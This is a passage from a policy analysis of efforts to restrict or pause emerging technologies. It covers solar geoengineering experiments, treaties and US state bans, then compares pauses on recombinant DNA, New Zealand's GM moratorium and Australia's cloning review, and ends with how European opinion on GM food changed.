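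In 2023, Make Sunsets, a small American company, began launching weather balloons containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide. It sells "cooling credits" to consumers, although nobody has verified the cooling. SRM360 calls the effort unscientific. By 2025, the company had attracted the attention of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and SRM360 still described the launches as under way. The start-up Stardust has also discussed outdoor tests, but it is unclear whether it has run any.

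ARIA's programme is much larger and more careful. It has £56.8 million for 22 projects, including five outdoor experiments.

| ARIA experiment | What the team would do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pump seawater onto the ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens, starting with 0.1 square km | Under way since January |
| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Spray seawater | Continues earlier Australian work, with more outdoor tests planned |
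| Cloud brightening, UK | Spray seawater for 5 to 10 minutes at a time | Planning; no outdoor test before 2028 |
| Charged fog, UK | Use drones to charge a patch of fog the size of a football field | Equipment tests this winter; charging in winter 2027 if approved |
| Mineral dust in the stratosphere | Expose milligrams of dust in a container on a glider, then bring it all back | Planning; no site chosen |

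ARIA's rules seem to draw on lessons from the earlier cancellations. According to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), teams must consult local people, publish an independent environmental assessment and make any patents free for research. An oversight committee reviews each plan, although ARIA's chief executive has the final say. The effects of any experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Watson now has ARIA funding too, for drones that fly through volcanic plumes, so he can study volcanic particles without needing permission to release any.

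### Restriction or delay

In 2023, AI Impacts concluded from the history of geoengineering that small groups can block individual projects and that preventing research can prevent implementation. The cancelled experiments in Kiruna and Alameda support the first claim. The second remains untested because no government is known to have been trying to deploy the technology, so the lack of deployment is not evidence that the cancellations prevented it.

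The cancellations did restrict one activity, the release of reflective particles in the stratosphere. Fifteen years after SPICE, even Britain's generously funded programme plans no such release and will keep its mineral dust in a box. Protest and the institutions that responded to it probably deserve some credit for this caution, though many climate scientists disliked the idea of releasing particles anyway.

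Campaigns seem to have only delayed other activities, or not affected them at all. Alameda's council stopped cloud brightening there, but the Australian team, which had started earlier, carried on. Most of SPICE continued indoors, and Harvard kept its geoengineering research programme after SCoPEx ended. The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Temple (2024), in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". SATAN and Make Sunsets fit that description fairly well, but there is no evidence that either would have cancelled its launches if SCoPEx had flown. A more defensible criticism is that protest works best against people who ask permission, so the releases that went ahead were those from which scientists could learn least.

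An informal restriction like this can also disappear quickly. Before 2006, scientists mostly avoided writing about geoengineering and published one or two papers a year. Then the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued that they should reconsider it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor work may be approaching a similar change. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for campaigners who want to stop the technology, found that funding for stratospheric research was increasing massively.

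## Treaties and laws against solar geoengineering

When researchers cancel a test, another team can still propose the same experiment, so opponents of solar geoengineering have also sought treaties and laws that would apply to everyone. Most of the international texts are non-binding or not yet in force. The clearest legal bans come from three American states, where many supporters of the bans believed that secret spraying was already under way.

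| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | Nobody | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Small, controlled scientific studies | Reaffirmed in 2024 |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Countries that accept it, once it is in force | Ocean fertilisation, with room to add other techniques | Legitimate research with a permit | Not in force; nine acceptances by 2025 |
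| Two UN Environment Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Neither adopted |
| Mexico's announcement, 2023 | Nobody, without a law behind it | Solar geoengineering experiments in Mexico | None clearly stated | No clear sign of a law |
| Non-Use Agreement, proposed in 2022 | Countries that join | Public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment, international promotion | Other climate research | No country had adopted it by 2025 |
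| Laws in Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida | People and firms in those states | Releases meant to alter weather, temperature or sunlight | None for research | In force |

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

Nearly every country belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, though the United States does not. In October 2010, its members agreed on a text against any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. The wording, which appears in the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, only "invites" governments to "consider the guidance", so a country that ignores it breaks no obligation.

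The decision exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and first assess the environmental effects. SRM360 takes this to include carefully regulated outdoor experiments, although "controlled setting" could also mean a laboratory. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), points out that the decision covers only activities that may affect biodiversity, which generally excludes the smallest experiments anyway. On that reading, the decision probably would not have covered SCoPEx, with its 2 kg of mineral dust.

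Campaigners call the decision a moratorium. SRM360 says that label is misleading, because governments only invited one another to consider a prohibition and no country had adopted one on that basis by 2025. SRM360 is right about the decision's legal force. When the convention's secretariat asked members in 2013 and 2015 what they had done about the decision, Britain, Bolivia, Canada, Estonia and France replied. The members later noted that "very few Parties" had done so.

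Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed their 2010 decision on geoengineering in 2012, 2016 and 2024. That last year, Pacific island states led by Fiji made the case for precaution. According to the ETC Group (2024), the newest version urges members to ensure that the decision is put into practice. This wording is firmer than an invitation, but it does not oblige members to act. So far, the decision has been useful mainly as a text that governments and campaigners can cite in political arguments.

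### The London Protocol amendment

The London Protocol is a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea. In October 2013, its members adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, describes the amendment in *Marine geoengineering* as a future legally binding regime. The only technique the amendment lists is ocean fertilisation, in which a ship adds iron or another nutrient to the water so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. Members could permit this only for legitimate research that had passed a risk assessment.

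Ocean fertilisation removes carbon dioxide rather than reflecting sunlight, so the amendment does not yet cover any form of solar geoengineering. Members could add marine cloud brightening later. In 2025, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, they were still working on a draft framework for assessing "marine albedo modification", which means making the ocean or the clouds above it more reflective. A treaty about dumping at sea would be very hard to extend to particles released from an aircraft in the stratosphere.

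The amendment is also far from taking effect. Two-thirds of the Protocol's more than 50 members, or about 35, must accept it, and it will then bind only those that have accepted. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* sets out this rule for an earlier change to the same treaty. Britain was the first to accept, in 2016, and nine members had done so by 2025. At about one a year, the amendment would enter into force around 2050.

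Members agreed in 2025 on a plan to win more acceptances. They are also discussing how to interpret a condition that nobody should profit directly from an experiment. A strict interpretation would prevent a company from selling credits for a test at sea, the way Make Sunsets sells them for its balloons.

### Failed UN talks and Mexico's announcement

Governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on either of the two resolutions proposed on solar geoengineering (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*), even though neither would have had legal force. Switzerland led both attempts, and neither draft would have banned anything. The 2019 draft asked for an assessment of the technology, and the 2024 draft asked for a group of experts.

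Sur's *El negocio de tapar el sol con un dedo*, a Colombian article, describes how countries split over solar geoengineering research. One group would accept a shared collection of information if it included material from Indigenous peoples, women's organisations and civil society, but would not support research aimed at developing the technology. This group wanted an international mechanism to ensure that nobody uses it. The United States, Canada, Britain and Japan backed research. The UN talks on a cloning treaty had failed over a similar split.

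In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry and science council promised a strategy to prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, after Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Baja California Sur without telling the government or nearby communities. The company did not track or recover the balloons, so it could not report their effects. The government's press release, Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), cited the 2010 biodiversity decision as a moratorium still in force.

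Mexico's government said in a press release that it would not allow solar geoengineering experiments. Newspapers reported this as a national ban, but the press release had no legal force. Three months later, in Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), the government repeated its position while officials were still studying what legal measures they needed. It also said that any such activity required the free, prior and informed consent of the Indigenous communities whose land it used. This leaves some doubt about whether Mexico objected to all experiments or only to those without consent. In 2025, SRM360 could not establish whether a ban had ever followed.

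The announcement nevertheless affected Make Sunsets, which would stop launching balloons in Mexico until it could work with the government, according to *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (de la Garza, 2023). The company was still launching them elsewhere two years later.

### The proposed Non-Use Agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics published the most ambitious proposal, an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Its campaign, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, argues that today's international institutions cannot govern planetary cooling fairly or effectively. Countries that joined would make five commitments:

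- give no public money to develop the technology
- allow no outdoor experiments
- grant no patents on it
- not deploy it, even if somebody else developed it
- not promote it as a policy option in international bodies

About 500 scientists from 61 countries have signed, by Sur's count, but SRM360 found that no country had adopted the non-use agreement. Some governments support the general idea. African environment ministers called in 2023 for a global mechanism to ensure non-use, and the countries that opposed research at the UN Environment Assembly wanted something similar. Neither position commits a government to all five of the agreement's points. Britain, by contrast, has funded ARIA's programme with public money.

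The academics say governments could decide later how long the agreement should last. SRM360 replies that the agreement amounts to a ban, because its core is a mutual promise not to develop or deploy the technology and the academics give no conditions for ending it. That description seems fair, because a country hoping to learn more before deciding would have no obvious way to do so under the agreement, apart from general climate research.

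Moratoriums that allow small experiments have had more success with policymakers, according to SRM360. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group, recommended one in 2023 for any activity that risks significant harm across borders. At the end of 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed an EU-wide halt to deployment and large experiments. The European Commission was still reviewing that advice in 2025. Such a halt might help researchers by reassuring the public that nobody is allowed to move from a small test to deployment.

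### American state bans

Tennessee enacted the first state ban on solar geoengineering in 2024, and Louisiana and Florida followed in 2025. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Florida and Tennessee laws are broad enough to also cover ordinary weather modification. Cloud seeding, which tries to produce rain or snow, has been used since the 1940s, so the two laws restrict an existing technology along with one that nobody has deployed.

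The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counts 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 states since 2023, and three outright bans. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* shows 37 states as of July 2026, and its tracker includes bills that would only require people to disclose their activities. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* names only Tennessee and Florida as states with bans, but the Houston report and several other sources also include Louisiana.

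Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the 2026 sessions and passed one, Megan Husted wrote that August in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. She does not name the new law, but it is probably narrower than the bans in Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida, because she still lists only those three states as having bans. Three bans from 133 bills is a success rate of about 2%. Legislators often introduce the same bill more than once, so a fairer figure may be three of the 38 states, or 8%.

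The United States has no federal ban on solar geoengineering. In 2025, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced the Clear Skies Act, which would have criminalized weather modification and research on climate intervention. It did not become law.

Much of the support for these bills came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the white lines behind aircraft contain toxic chemicals, which governments spray to control the weather or even people's minds. The lines are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes. SRM360 found language and concerns from this theory in all the state bills it reviewed, and thinks that networks of conservative activists loosely coordinate the campaign for the bills. *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering* (Harvey, 2025) reported that far-right and anti-vaccine groups had joined the campaign. Husted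 also names supporters of the Make America Healthy Again movement.

Florida's law shows the influence of belief in chemtrails most clearly, because it requires regulators and airport officials to respond when citizens report them. Louisiana's bill passed even though one legislator complained about having to discuss "things that I don’t see and that aren’t real".

These activists have little in common with the scientists behind the Non-Use Agreement or the Saami Council, who oppose solar geoengineering because it might be used in the future. Yet Florida now prohibits outdoor experiments and deployment, two of the five things the scientists asked governments to rule out. The state bans would probably have passed without the scientists' campaign, since nothing suggests that it had much influence on them.

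The chemtrail campaign is unusual among campaigns against technologies not yet deployed because its members believed that aircraft were already poisoning them and their families. They therefore did not face the usual difficulty of describing hypothetical victims. Legislators could easily meet their demand because no company or university had to stop doing anything. This may help explain why the bans passed in three states, but not why so many similar bills failed elsewhere.

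The University of Houston report argues that states would protect the public better by requiring permits. A researcher would then have to disclose an experiment, and the state could refuse it or impose conditions. Permits are sensible if legislators want to control real experiments, but they would not satisfy someone who believes the government is doing the spraying, because the government would also issue the permits.

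### Does precaution require non-use?

In November 2026 an international group of legal, social and natural scientists, led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam, argued in an article that international law already points towards non-use of solar geoengineering. The university's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises the article. Aarti Gupta, a member of the group, also helped write the 2022 proposal for a Non-Use Agreement.

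One legal argument against solar geoengineering is based on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause serious harm. International courts have recently confirmed that precaution is part of this duty. Precaution normally means holding back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. But only a test close to full deployment could supply that evidence, and it would expose people to the risks it was supposed to measure. On this argument, states should allow no development, outdoor experiments or deployment, though general atmospheric and climate research could continue.

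Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors mainly criticize a working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May 2026. The paper found that solar geoengineering is not a viable response to climate change at present, but called further research under global oversight prudent. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors think the paper treats political problems as gaps in knowledge. They argue that more data would not settle who may decide on the planet's temperature, and that giving people a part in overseeing research would not give them the power to make that decision.

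They also reject the argument that the world may need the technology to limit warming above 1.5°C. They consider a large overshoot a failure to meet the Paris Agreement's goal, and argue that managing it by reflecting sunlight would only make that failure worse.

Husted defends the kind of experiments these lawyers would prohibit, though she was answering American legislators. She argues that cutting emissions may not work fast enough to avoid tipping points such as the collapse of a major Atlantic current. She says scientists need field research to learn how the methods would affect health and crops, including whether they would do more harm than good. She adds that if another country develops the technology, American scientists will need to know enough to check its claims. She wants transparent oversight that lets affected communities criticise and even veto experiments.

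Her comparison with vaccines is weak, and the Amsterdam group has the better argument on this point. She says a ban on vaccine research would have led to 154 million deaths, but scientists can learn whether a vaccine works by testing it on volunteers, and they cannot test solar geoengineering by cooling a small sample of the planet.

The group's conclusion goes further than that argument supports. A test as small as SCoPEx would expose nobody to the risks of deployment, so anyone who wants to prohibit it as a precaution also has to show that small tests make deployment more likely. Opponents made this slippery-slope argument against SPICE.

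Governments have not read precaution as strictly either. They cited it in the 2010 biodiversity decision but exempted small studies. In 2012 they noted that precaution and the general duties of states would form "an incomplete basis for global regulation" of geoengineering, and they recalled this statement in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*. The court opinions that the Amsterdam group relies on are newer and may have strengthened those duties. Even so, it is hard to read a total ban on outdoor experiments into law that governments called an incomplete basis for regulation.

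### What would stop a determined state or company

None of these limits would stop a determined government. It could decline the invitation in the biodiversity decision, stay out of the London Protocol amendment and refuse to sign a Non-Use Agreement. If the Amsterdam group is right about due diligence, such a government might still be acting unlawfully, but another country would need to find a court with jurisdiction, and the particles might be in the air long before it ruled.

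Other governments would also need to know who was doing what in the atmosphere. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a set of scenarios funded by ARIA, recommends monitoring this independently, which would be useful to countries whether they support or oppose the technology. The scenarios also suggest that rivalry, self-defence or the cost of living may influence a decision to deploy more than climate science does. A government acting for such reasons would probably worry more about retaliation than about a non-binding text.

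A company is easier to stop, but only where a ban applies. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida can punish a firm that releases particles there. Together they cover less than 0.1% of the Earth's surface, and stratospheric winds carry particles across borders, so the firm could launch from somewhere else and cool much the same area. Make Sunsets, a Californian company, had already carried out its early launches in Mexico, then left when the Mexican government objected.

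A company such as Stardust, which wants to sell its particles to governments, needs customers far more than it needs any particular launch site. A Non-Use Agreement would take away its patents and its buyers in every country that joined, so it could be more effective against companies than any law now in force. To work, it would have to include the countries rich enough to pay for deployment, and several of those, including Britain, Canada and Japan, have been supporting research instead.

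## Temporary pauses and what happened when they ended

Some critics of the proposed Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering complained that it set no conditions for ending. Other halts have an end date, a condition for ending or a scheduled review, and each offers something different to people who want to proceed.

| Kind of halt | If nobody acts | What the side that wants to proceed gets |
|---|---|---|
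| Pause with an end date | The halt ends | A date to plan for, and opponents who need a new law |
| Pause with a condition | The halt continues | A list of things to do before work can resume |
| Ban with a scheduled review | The ban continues | An official hearing on a known date |
| Permanent ban | The ban continues | Only the chance to campaign for repeal |

Whether a restriction lapses or continues by default matters because new laws are hard to pass. Suppose campaigners have a 30% chance of getting a parliament to extend a pause, and their opponents would have the same chance of getting it to repeal a permanent ban. The pause then has a 30% chance of surviving and the ban a 70% chance, although neither side has become more popular.

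When a pause is meant to last until certain conditions are met, whoever judges those conditions has power over how long it lasts. The European governments that stopped approving GM crops in 1999 judged for themselves whether their conditions had been met and had enough votes to block approvals, which helped the pause last nearly five years.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. By the early 1970s, scientists could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

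*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call in 1971. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack rang to object. Three years later, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The paper asked scientists only to think carefully before linking other animal DNA in this way.

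The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the halt had a likely end date. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

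About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They still knew little about the hazards, partly because they had stopped the experiments that could have revealed them. They made more progress on preventing spread. The biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, which means using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and one group worked on designing a safer virus. On the final morning, seven months after the pause began, they voted overwhelmingly for a statement Brenner had proposed: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over."

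Only four or five people voted against the conference's full provisional statement. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson wanted to end the halt without such strict rules, while Cohen objected to approving a text whose final wording he had not seen.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment.

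| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should be no more harmful than the old | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
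| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The statement still deferred the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious organisms or genes for toxins. Its risk ratings were interim, and scientists were expected to revise them up or down with experience.

The day after the conference, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. It paid for most of the research, so scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding, and other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*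 counts at least twelve bills in Congress to regulate the work, none of which passed. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, preferred guidelines to legislation because guidelines were easier to revise.

In January 1979 the NIH eased the rules for work with *E. coli*, after experiments produced no harmful effects, and made researchers' institutions responsible for enforcing them. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, so the strict rules lasted several times as long as the halt they replaced. Some elements of the Asilomar agreement were still in the guidelines when he wrote in 1991.

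The scientists who judged whether the condition had been met also wanted to do the experiments. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking it to continue the halt until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. But outsiders might not have decided very differently. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to a local pause on some of the work while an eight-member citizens' board studied the risks. The city council then allowed the research to resume under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

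### New Zealand's moratorium on GM releases

A royal commission in New Zealand spent a year studying genetic modification and recommended in July 2001 that the country proceed carefully, against the wishes of most people who had made submissions. The government accepted the commission's general approach but wanted two years to prepare before anyone released a genetically modified organism. The law made the resulting moratorium expire automatically on 29 October 2003 (Ministry for the Environment, 2003).

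The moratorium stopped very little. Marian Hobbs, the environment minister, said in a speech, *Genetic Modification Summit* (2001), that nobody had ever applied to release a GM organism under the existing law and that the government expected no applications soon. The moratorium also exempted medicines and emergencies. Hobbs said contained field tests could continue, and six were under way, although some accounts call the moratorium a ban on field trials. One test involved up to 330 pine trees, and the researchers had to destroy most of them by the time the trees were six years old, or sooner if cones began to grow. The government also tightened the conditions for such tests, and those changes, unlike the moratorium, were permanent.

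Officials used the two years to prepare for releases. Under the old law, the regulator could not attach environmental controls to a release it approved. The new law created conditional release, which let the regulator approve an organism and limit its use. A Ministry for the Environment paper says the government had already "clearly signalled its intention" to let the moratorium lapse.

The sociologist Thomas O'Brien has studied the campaign to make New Zealand's pause on genetic engineering permanent. *Camping, Climbing Trees and Marching to Parliament* (O'Brien, 2015) identified 357 environmental protests in the country from newspaper reports between 1997 and 2013. Protests against genetic engineering surged in September 2003, when Greenpeace and Mothers Against Genetic Engineering held large, colourful demonstrations in the main cities and at Parliament. The protests peaked with marches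 on 13 October (O'Brien, 2017).

Two days later, Parliament voted 92 to 24 to pass the bill, which allowed releases case by case (O'Neill 2003, *NZ biotech welcomes govt's GM decision*). Two-thirds of residents wanted a longer moratorium (Fickling 2003, *New Zealand to allow trials of GM crops as two-year ban ends*), but only about a fifth of the votes in Parliament were against the bill.

The campaigners needed the government to pass a new law, but the government could achieve its own aim by letting the old one expire. Ministers could also say that ending the moratorium would not by itself lead to any releases. When the Green Party's advertisements suggested otherwise, Hobbs replied in a statement on Scoop that every application would still need the regulator's approval, after the public had a chance to comment.

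Protest then collapsed. O'Brien argues that the political question of whether to keep the moratorium had given way to technical questions about individual applications. The campaign had focused on the national government and had few local networks. It also had few places to protest, because nobody knew where future trials would be. Opponents of mining adapted better, since a mine has a known location and neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but newspapers may also have become less likely to report small protests after the vote, which would make the collapse look steeper in O'Brien's data than it was.

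New Zealand still has no large-scale commercial GM farming. *If You Plant It, They Will Come* (O'Brien, 2021) therefore considers the campaign ultimately successful, because it kept enough public support to make adoption unviable for the state. That gives the campaign too much credit, because the government did lift the moratorium. Nobody had applied to release a GM organism before the moratorium, so weak commercial interest may explain much of the result, along with strict rules and the value of a GM-free reputation to exporters.

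That reputation still affects politics. In late 2024, the government proposed a Gene Technology Bill to loosen the rules. New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, refused to support it without major changes, citing the country's position in export markets as a "GE Free Nation" (RNZ's *NZ First to withhold support for Gene Tech bill*, 2025). The NZ Herald reported that most of the 15,000 public submissions opposed the bill and that it had stalled before the November 2026 election. The final count left the coalition without a majority and dependent on the centrist Opportunity Party (Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Opportunity's *Gene Technology Policy* supports modernising the rules but rejects the bill in its current form.

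### Australia's cloning ban and its review

In 2002 Australia banned all human cloning, for research as well as reproduction. The ban had no end date, but an independent committee had to review the law after three years, according to *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008). If Parliament ignored the committee, the ban would continue.

John Lockhart, a former federal judge, chaired the review. According to *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* (Beran, 2005), his committee of lawyers, scientists and an ethicist received more than 1,000 written submissions and heard from more than 100 people in six months. Lockhart said it was important for Australia to remain a leader in ethically sound research.

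The Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* lists the committee's 54 proposals, including one to continue the ban on reproductive cloning and another to license scientists to make cloned embryos for research. Scientists would not be allowed to put these embryos in a woman's body or grow them for more than 14 days. The committee also wanted to let them use animal eggs, to reduce the need for women's eggs.

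Australia's Parliament amended the law in 2006 to allow research cloning under licence. The bill still prohibited implanting a cloned embryo in a human or an animal, according to a parliamentary comparison of the bill with the committee's proposals. Parliament also narrowed the law's name from the Prohibition of Human Cloning Act to the Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act.

The review gave supporters of research cloning a date, a public hearing and then an official report in their favour. Opponents still benefited from the fact that the ban would continue if Parliament did nothing, but the review made inaction harder. Only one of the two bans survived, probably because many scientists wanted to make cloned embryos for research, while hardly anyone was asking to clone a child. The procedure alone cannot explain the difference, since both bans went through the same review.

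The amended law required another review, which Peter Heerey led. The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the independent review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning* recommended keeping the law's basic structure. Most of its 33 recommendations clarified, updated or kept existing rules, so a scheduled review does not always loosen a restriction.

### Is a pause easier to win and harder to keep?

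New Zealand offers the closest comparison, because the same prime minister's government accepted a two-year pause in 2001 and refused a permanent one in 2003. This fits the idea that a temporary pause is easier to win, but the pause itself had changed the situation. By 2003 the government had new rules to offer, so it could argue that the moratorium had served its purpose. It would have had a weaker argument against a permanent ban in 2001, though campaigners might well have lost then too.

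Permanent bans are sometimes easy to win. Australia banned cloning outright in 2002, and many other countries had already banned reproductive cloning with little resistance. The review clause in Australia's law may have made the ban easier to accept, at least for supporters of research cloning. A pause is probably easier to win than a permanent ban mainly when a sizeable group wants to go ahead with the technology and would accept a delay but not a ban.

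The evidence that pauses are harder to keep is stronger. The recombinant DNA halt ended after seven months, and New Zealand's moratorium ended on the day set by law. In both cases, the people in charge intended from the start to resume and used the time to prepare the rules. A pause of this kind is a step toward approval, and Australia's ban on research cloning became one too, although its supporters had not intended that.

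The lasting restrictions came from the rules that followed the pauses. Australia kept its ban on reproductive cloning, and New Zealand has had no commercial GM crops in more than two decades of requiring case-by-case approval. Neither rule has yet faced much pressure from people who want to do what it restricts. Where that pressure was strong, as with recombinant DNA, only safety precautions lasted, and regulators relaxed them as the evidence improved.

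Campaigners who win a pause have good reason to work on the rules that will replace it. In New Zealand, the public could still take part in the regulator's hearings after the pause ended in October 2003. O'Brien thinks opponents could have used the hearings to continue the campaign locally, but by then they had few local groups left.

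## Winning support against a harm that has not happened

The New Zealanders who marched in October 2003 were protesting against crops that nobody had yet applied to grow. It is hard to get people to join such campaigns because they give something up now by marching or boycotting, while the predicted harm may never come or may fall on somebody else.

Campaigners have won support against harms that have not happened in three ways: by drawing on fear of a related event that did happen, by naming an injustice that people can already see, and by linking the new technology to a familiar image. All three helped opponents of GM food in Europe, where pollsters asked people about GM food before and after opinion changed.

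### How far opinion moved

Eurobarometer, the EU's series of opinion surveys, covered GM food in 1996 and again in November 1999. According to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000), interviewers described GM food as using modern biotechnology to make foods higher in protein, keep longer or taste different. They then asked whether it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

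The researchers counted people as opponents if they called GM food risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters answered yes to those three, whether or not they saw a risk. The headline figures cover only these two groups, the "decided public", who made up about half the sample. Among them, opposition across the EU rose from 39% to 53%.

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports the share of supporters among the decided public in each country. The rest were opponents.

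| Opponents of GM food, share of the decided public | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 46% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | 37% | 52% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 35% | 52% |

Harrison, who estimated how much protest contributed to Europe's moratorium, gives 51% for Britain in 1999, slightly below the survey's own figure.

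As a share of everyone interviewed, however, opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. The surveys questioned different people each time, so they cannot show who changed their minds, but GM food seems to have lost more supporters than it gained opponents. That loss of support may have been enough, because it left fewer voters likely to object if a minister blocked a crop.

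### Mad cow disease, soya and a sheep

After Britain's health minister linked mad cow disease, or BSE, to a fatal human illness in March 1996, many people stopped believing officials who told them that food was safe. BSE has nothing to do with genetic modification, but Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, found that a quarter of newspaper articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or something related to it. That February, when a BBC reporter relayed the argument that GM food was different because scientists knew a lot about what food contains, the presenter, John Humphrys, answered, "Well, they told us that about BSE".

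The first large GM imports arrived in the autumn of 1996, when American exporters shipped soya and maize with GM and conventional crops mixed together. British shoppers had accepted GM food until then, and the GM tomato paste that two supermarket chains introduced in 1995 and 1996 met little resistance. Durant and Lindsey argue that the soya changed the debate because people would now eat GM ingredients without knowing or choosing to. Shoppers could resent this existing injustice without believing that the soya was dangerous. Gaskell also thinks that missing labels and the loss of choice were the public's crucial concern, more than damage to the environment.

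Dolly the sheep gave people an image for their fears about genetic technology. When her cloning was reported in February 1997, one British headline celebrated a world first, but within a day newspapers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream". Within three days, according to Gaskell, they had moved from cloned animals to eugenics and designer babies. Newspapers were soon calling GM products "Frankenstein food", a phrase readers understood without explanation.

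Polling suggests that people reacted to more than the word "cloning". In 1999, Eurobarometer asked about cloning animals such as sheep to get milk for making medicines and vaccines, and separately about cloning human cells or tissues to replace a patient's diseased ones. Neither question asked about cloning a child. On balance, Europeans opposed cloning the animals and moderately supported cloning the cells or tissues, even though both uses were medical. Gaskell suggests that people distinguish between copying a whole creature and copying a part, and that Dolly made them wonder whether cloned people would be next.

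The unease about whole animals lasted. In a 2010 survey, only 18% of those with an opinion wanted to encourage cloning farm animals so that their offspring would give better meat and milk. Respondents were told that critics had ethical objections.

Mad cow disease, the soya imports and Dolly were all trigger events for the campaign against GM food, but none showed that GM food was harmful. They also do not fully explain the change in opinion. Optimism about biotechnology was already falling in Britain, France and Greece between 1991 and 1993. People in every EU country heard about mad cow disease and Dolly, yet opposition rose by 30 percentage points in Greece and by three in the Netherlands. Gaskell thinks an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts, may explain the rise in Greece.

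### Organising before the event

Some activists conclude that a movement has to exist before the trigger event. Critics of GM crops were questioning their safety and usefulness long before any reached the market, according to the researchers Rachel Schurman and William Munro, whom Van Dyck and colleagues cite. Germany's Green Party and Britain's Green Alliance were doing so in the 1980s, when most people had barely heard of the technology.

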